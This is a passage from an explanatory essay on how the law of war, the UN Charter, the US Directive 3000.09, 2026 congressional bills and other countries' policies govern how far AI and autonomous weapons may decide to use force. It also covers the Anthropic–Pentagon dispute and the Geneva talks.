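A commander can also be morally responsible for deciding not to use AI. Choosing a familiar but less accurate method when a well-tested system would spare more civilians means accepting avoidable deaths. If software that spots civilians becomes reliable and widely available, using it may also become a legal duty, as one of the feasible precautions that Article 57 requires.

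### When the decision is whether to use force at all

Targeting law applies to how a state fights, whether or not it had any right to start. That second issue belongs to the UN Charter. Article 2(4) forbids states to use or threaten force against each other. The main exceptions are force that the Security Council authorises and self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". Both bodies of law use the word proportionality, but they mean different things by it:

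| | Targeting law | UN Charter |
|---|---|---|
| Question | May we attack this target in this way? | May our country use force, and how much? |
| Necessary condition | The target is military | An armed attack has occurred, or on some views is imminent |
| Proportionality | Civilian harm from one attack against its military advantage | The whole response against what it takes to end the armed attack |
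| Usual decision-maker | A commander | A government |

An attack can follow the rules on targeting and still break the rules on when a state may use force. In the earlier border example, a drone that fires at the radar kills only soldiers, so it may comply fully with targeting law. But the International Court of Justice reserves the term "armed attack" for force that is serious in its scale and effects, and a radar beam damages nothing. Unless a missile was about to follow, the drone's government would have had no right to use force in self-defense.

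Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, expect this problem to arise first in cyber operations, which can move too fast for people. Striking back at an intruder may need to be justified as self-defence, while only cutting one's own network off from the intruder does not. A system that strikes back would have to work out whether the intrusion is an armed attack, a lesser use of force or something else, choose a response that the law permits for that category, and keep it necessary and proportionate.

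An enemy could also exploit a system that retaliates automatically. The enemy could route an intrusion through a third country's power grid so that the victim's system damages that grid in response, which could start a war between two countries that had no quarrel. Two such systems facing each other could also start a flash war, one that escalates too quickly for people to intervene.

Whether such a counterattack is the state's decision depends on what "decision" means, but it is almost certainly the state's act, because the state's forces installed the system and switched it on. States are responsible for what their officials do even when those officials exceed their orders, and it would be odd if they were less responsible for what their equipment does.

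Whether the state has "used force" in the Charter's sense is less clear, because some lawyers exclude accidents. In a 2003 case about attacks in the Persian Gulf, the International Court of Justice gave weight to whether Iran had specifically intended to harm American ships. A government could argue that it never intended this particular counterattack. The better answer is that it intended the system to strike back at whatever matched the rule, so a counterattack that follows the rule is its use of force. A malfunction is closer to an accident, though the government would still owe an explanation and possibly compensation.

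But choosing the rule doesn't show that anyone judged this response necessary. Deeks and colleagues therefore recommend that automatic responses do only what is needed to halt the attack until a human can evaluate the situation, and that any wider counteroffensive wait for political and military leaders to decide. They consider accepting a machine whose individual steps nobody can predict, provided that all its actions stay within the law. They acknowledge the difficulty of turning a contested idea such as necessity into code.

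Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, agrees that this may not be possible and puts more emphasis on interruption. A state may defend itself only while force remains necessary. If the attacker backs down, or the Security Council takes effective measures, the response has to end, so a person must be able to stop it. Roscini also expects a state, before it responds with force, to demand that the attacker stop, unless the demand would be futile. The legal case for a reliable way to interrupt the response is thus stronger in the law of self-defence than in targeting law, where an army may lawfully fire a shell that nobody can recall.

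Software that only advises can also complicate responsibility. Some commentators would let a state act on a program's forecast that a neighbour's ruler will attack within five years. Roscini rejects this because the forecast gives only a probability of attack, and waiting longer leaves more time for peaceful alternatives. A leader who sincerely believed a false warning could still argue that the mistake rules out the intent required for the crime of aggression under the Rome Statute.

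For that reason, Roscini, like Deeks and colleagues, wants any warning to come with its grounds, such as troop movements on particular satellite images, and not just a figure of 90 per cent. Governments have another reason to insist on this, because Article 51 requires a state that uses force in self-defence to report it to the Security Council immediately. Deeks and colleagues doubt that "the computer told us to" will satisfy other states or the public.

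## Where governments have drawn the line

Governments can hold their own forces to stricter rules than the law of war, and several have written down how much of an attack a machine may decide. Few explicitly reserve a particular decision for people. Most require a suitable amount of human involvement and let officials or commanders judge what is suitable, so a policy's definitions and exemptions matter more than its general requirement.

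### The American directive

The United States has the most detailed public rule. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Because this requirement applies to the design, a weapon can satisfy it even if a commander gives an attack very little thought. A separate clause requires the people who authorise or operate a weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

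The vagueness lets the rule cover very different weapons. If a person had to approve every shot, a ship's automatic guns would be unusable, but a rule loose enough to allow those guns would be far too weak for a bomber over a city.

The directive sorts weapons into three categories. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once activated. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can also do this, but its operator can stop the attack before it does unacceptable damage.

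Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends largely on what counts as a specific target group. The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a particular model of tank. A semi-autonomous weapon can therefore carry out an order to attack the column on the coast road, while an order to attack any tank of a certain model in the valley requires an autonomous one. The distinction roughly depends on what was still undecided when the last human acted.

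Some weapons are harder to classify. A missile that finds its target only after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely that only its target will be in view when its seeker switches on. The classification can therefore depend on how crews use the missile as well as on its hardware.

The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia is also hard to classify. Its operators reportedly chose one gas station and left the drone to pick the exact target there. If the tanks at one gas station count as a discrete group, the drone was arguably semi-autonomous by American standards, and a similar American weapon would not have needed the extra review required for autonomous weapons. The law of war would still have applied to the choice of the gas station.

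The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists published, referred to intervention by "a human operator". The 2023 version dropped the word "human", but the meaning is the same because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

The directive does not apply to mines, cyber operations or systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover two of the examples discussed earlier, the landmine and the program that strikes back at a network intruder. Maven, which recommends targets and reportedly recommended the school in Minab, probably falls outside it as well. A lawyer could argue that such software becomes part of a weapon when it sends coordinates straight to a missile, since the directive's semi-autonomous category includes functions such as pointing out and ranking targets. The directive does not settle the point.

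### Reviews, exemptions and a waiver

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before units receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that engineers have shown they can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves.

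A modified weapon must be reviewed again if its software, missions, surroundings or targets change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. This is a sensible way to handle software updates. But the officials approve a type of weapon and never see the particular attacks, so their review cannot replace a check on whether the villagers have come back to their fields.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are supervised weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select objects, not people, as targets. The Phalanx gun fits this second exemption. Systems that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects are also exempt.

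The 2023 version added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles. Unlike the exemption for bases and crewed ships, it is not limited to intercepting attacks. Read literally, it could apply to a patrol drone that attacks a radar after the radar locks on to it, provided an operator could intervene. The radar counts as an object, even though attacking it would kill its crew and might start a war. Rules of engagement could still forbid the attack, but the review that might have identified the danger beforehand would not be required.

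The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or set a time limit. A waiver removes the special approvals, but the general requirement for human judgement still applies. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, describes a measure that would require the defense secretary to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and to give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Congress could then object, though possibly after the weapon was already in use.

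The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the United States might develop lethal ones if its competitors do, while a growing number of states want regulation or a ban.

### The order to rewrite the directive

*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reported that Pentagon officials expected to revise the policy as AI matured. On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum known as NSPM-11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). It set a 90-day deadline of 3 September for updating the directive.

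The new version must account for advances in AI and ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. The memorandum defines that chain as a succession of individuals, which suggests that a machine cannot be part of it. It also calls for AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. A system could meet that standard if a person monitored it and had a limited time to veto its actions, and perhaps also if an analyst reviewed its strikes the next day and changed the software.

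The memorandum omits the phrase about appropriate human judgement but does not repeal it. It says earlier administrations slowed AI down with "undue bureaucracy", so the senior reviews may be more at risk than the general principle. It also rescinds President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, along with guidance that listed forbidden uses.

The government had not published an updated directive by early December, three months after the deadline. The 2023 version is still the latest public one, and outsiders cannot be sure what the update changes. Some of the changes may stay secret, because the memorandum ordered a classified annex within the same 90 days.

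The Pentagon has also revised its doctrine on choosing targets. Life.ru, a Russian news site summarising a Bloomberg report from June, says that AI will have a more important role in target selection. Its headline says that the Pentagon will entrust the choice to AI, but the summary doesn't support that. A more important role could mean either ranking more candidates for a commander to examine or deciding which ones to attack.

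Plans for using the weapons have moved faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command to reach initial operations and says a nominee for commander will be named by 7 January. If Congress does not pass the legislation the command needs, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The command's mission, according to the memo, is to build cheap uncrewed forces quickly and in large numbers. The mission statement does not mention human judgement, although one would not expect it to set limits on attacks.

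### Bills in Congress

The Pentagon can change a directive without Congress, but not a law. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to write some of these limits into law in its draft *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, which it sent to the full Senate on 15 June. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

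According to Liang, this would mean that operators must be able to supervise each system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control through a fail-safe. Each system would also have to record how it selected targets and give its controllers enough data to monitor it. The Pentagon would maintain a register of failures and near misses. The draft would turn the directive's senior review into law.

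These requirements are an improvement because an inspector can check whether a weapon has a stop mechanism or keeps a record. But "intervention or termination" could mean a radio link or just a timer that ends the flight. Requiring a link would make a radar-hunting munition useless under heavy jamming, but with only a timer, nobody may be able to call off an attack when an ambulance arrives. The draft would also make the Pentagon's testing office check that the weapons work under realistic conditions, while the proposed budget would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

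The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" comes from Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes the provision as Kelly's, but Liang finds that the committee mostly followed a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and took substantial parts from Kelly's. Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, defines the phrase as an ability that a human has, which is weaker than a duty to use that ability on each target. "Responsibility" is also ambiguous, since a general can be responsible for an attack without ever having considered it.

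The draft would ban lethal force only where the "appropriate" level of human judgement is missing, which again relies on an undefined word, though a Bloomberg Law headline called it a proposed ban on "killer robots". The same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. Its draft would also prohibit using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target people inside the United States. The ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons is as firm as any other provision in the draft.

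Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, is stricter. It would apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, rank, recommend or attack targets. For each attack or class of attacks, the Pentagon would have to name a commander who exercises "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" and is accountable however much the AI contributed. A weapon could not widen its own limits without explicit human authorisation, which would rule out an armed version of the vehicle that took a longer detour because nobody answered. Commanders and operators would also have to analyse the software's output.

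Under the HALO Act, the named commander would be the highest-ranking officer with authority over the system, who may be far from the evidence. At 1,000 targets a day, a commander who spent ten hours reviewing them would have 36 seconds for each. In practice the commander would have to approve classes of attack, which the bill allows, and leave decisions about individual targets to other people or machines.

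Under the HALO Act, a drone that loses contact also could not select and attack targets "not previously selected by an authorized human operator". A similar rule in the 2012 directive disappeared in 2023. The HALO Act's clause covers classes of target as well as individual ones. Read strictly, it would let a munition attack a radar only if an operator had chosen that particular radar before the link failed. A looser reading would let the munition keep searching for enemy radars if the operator had chosen them as a class.

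Another clause is badly drafted. It requires the commander to review certain actions before a weapon takes them, but the list includes illegal actions, which Congress presumably means to forbid outright.

Representative Don Beyer's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* would require "appropriate levels of human command responsibility" for autonomous weapons and for AI-enabled systems, which might include the software that draws up target lists.

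None of these proposals had become law by early December, and the two chambers still had to agree on a common text. On 22 October the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was urging Congress to include strong limits on military AI. The previous year's act mostly created procedures. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it required a steering committee of senior officials for advanced AI and a standard way to assess the models the Pentagon uses. Neither requirement reserves a decision for a human, though both may prove useful.

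### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 Anthropic, a supplier to the US military, tried to set its own limits by refusing to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, notes that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly raised ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to permit any lawful use, and in late February it gave Anthropic a deadline to agree. It threatened, among other things, to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry to meet defence needs.

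Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged that decision in court.

Amodei argued that existing models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets on their own, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. But he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

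Pentagon officials replied that they did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, and that the law and their own policies already covered the matter. They objected to a supplier having any say over lawful military operations. They argued that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and that a commander should not have to worry during a battle about whether a company approves.

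Anthropic and the Pentagon were closer on autonomous weapons than their quarrel suggests, since neither proposed letting Claude select and kill people at that point. Anthropic did not want to rely on a policy that the Pentagon could rewrite, and the Pentagon did not want to depend on terms that a company could enforce against it.

Both had a point. A developer often knows best how its software fails, as did the manufacturer who warned about the stacked pipes, so it should be free to refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. But its refusal doesn't bind other developers, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. The contract language OpenAI published barred its system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy "requires human control". Since the directive requires human judgement rather than control, this limit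 may exclude very little.

In its June memorandum, the government responded to the dispute by requiring agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year. Preventing unannounced changes is wise, but the rule against blocking use is more troubling. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and an official could treat such a refusal as a forbidden block, even if the request was reckless.

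A company can therefore withhold its help, but it can't set the limit for a country. The Pentagon can set a limit and later change or waive it. A legislature is better placed to set the outer limit because it debates in public and a new defence secretary can't repeal its laws. Congress has been slow to do so, and until it passes a law, the limits will depend mainly on the Pentagon's policy and whatever its suppliers can negotiate.

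### Britain, France and China

Britain's policy is to have "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence set this out in June 2022 in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, its policy on military AI. People may supervise the system live or set limits on how it operates. The ministry gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the ship's defences may have to fire faster than a person can react.

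This wording allows for the difference between the open sea and a crowded town, but it does not specify who judges the context or what happens when it changes after launch. In 2023, a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, because it is hard to make policy about something undefined, but the government declined. Without a definition, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a new weapon complies, although an early definition can become outdated or leave loopholes.

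France distinguishes between fully and partly autonomous lethal weapons, as its defence ministry's ethics committee explained in a 2021 opinion. A fully autonomous weapon could change its own operating rules, including its rules for attacking, and act without commanders assessing the situation. The committee advised France to renounce such weapons. With a partly autonomous weapon, commanders assess the situation and then assign the weapon tasks within limits of time, place and circumstance. These tasks may include identifying and attacking targets.

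France therefore reserves for humans the commander's assessment and the choice of limits. That is worth protecting, but the machine may still choose whom to kill within those limits. In the reported trial near Bakhmut, people chose the search area, and nothing suggests that the drones rewrote their own rules. Under France's definition, the drones would probably fall into the permitted category, subject to the law of war, although they are close to what most people imagine a "fully autonomous" weapon to be.

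China's definition is narrower still. In a working paper for the Geneva talks in July 2022, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five characteristics. Such a weapon is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of conditions or targets, and learns from its surroundings so that its abilities exceed what people expected.

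The paper describes a single kind of weapon with all five features, so a weapon apparently needs all of them to count as unacceptable. The Zaporizhzhia drone would not count, since it was looking for a particular kind of object and there is no sign that it learned in flight. Any off switch might be enough to make a weapon acceptable. China does require acceptable systems to stay under human control, to comply with the law of war and to allow people to suspend them at any time. Taken seriously, this last requirement is stricter than the American directive, because people could not suspend a weapon that had lost its radio link. The paper does not provide for inspections, so other countries would have to take China's word for how it applies the rule.

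Armies would give up almost nothing under a ban on weapons that ignore orders and attack at random, because no commander wants such weapons. The argument for bans this narrow is that powerful countries might accept them. Commanders would still make most of the choices that the French and Chinese definitions leave open.

### The Geneva talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked an expert group to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026, but they did not decide whether it would be binding. The UN secretary-general had called for a binding treaty by 2026.

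The 2025 drafts referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This phrase combined Britain's "context-appropriate" with America's "judgement" and added "control", the word campaigners wanted. That September, 42 countries declared the text good enough to start negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a step that all the others support.

Although the Red Cross had wanted a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, the conference ended on 20 November 2026 without one. Governments can keep talking, but they have no agreed instruction to turn the draft into law.

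In the years before the conference, Russia, India and the United States were among the main opponents of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Russia has maintained that the law of war already covers these weapons and that new rules are unnecessary. India has called a treaty premature and worries that it would stigmatise useful technology. American officials have generally preferred national policies and voluntary standards, and argued that these weapons may reduce harm to civilians. Military advantage also matters, since a country that expects to be good at making these weapons has little reason to give them up.

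In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for further consultations on autonomous weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The United States voted against a similar resolution the next year. But these votes were about holding more talks, and some of the countries in favour might reject a particular treaty.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it in a forum where opponents have no veto, as happened with the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. The treaty could then be stricter, and it might also influence countries that don't join by making the weapons disreputable. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the countries most likely to use them would protect few people at first.

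### Three decisions under each rule

The table applies these texts to three cases: a ship's gun in automatic mode, a munition that searches for radars, and an officer who approves a target after glancing at a software recommendation. The Senate draft and the HALO Act are proposals. All the texts leave room for a machine to decide in the first two cases. They are weakest on the third, the officer's approval, because none sets a minimum check that would clearly have required someone to look up the school in Minab.

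| Rule | A ship's gun fires at an incoming missile | A munition attacks any enemy radar in a search area | An officer approves a software recommendation after a glance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | Allowed without senior review if the ship has a crew and an operator can intervene | Allowed after two senior approvals, or with a waiver of the review | Probably not covered, unless the software is part of a weapon |
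| Senate committee draft, 2026 | Allowed with supervision and a way to stop it | Allowed after review, but a timer may or may not count as a way to stop it | Requires "appropriate" judgement but sets no minimum check |
| HALO Act, 2026 | Allowed, with a named commander accountable | Allowed within set limits, but unclear once the link fails | The officer must analyse the output if the software is part of a weapon |
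| British policy, 2022 | Allowed | Allowed if the limits set beforehand suit the context | No minimum check |
| French ethics committee, 2021 | Allowed as partly autonomous | Allowed if commanders assess the situation and set limits | Outside both categories of weapon |
| Chinese working paper, 2022 | Allowed if people can suspend it | Allowed if people can suspend it, and probably not "unacceptable" even if they can't | Not covered |
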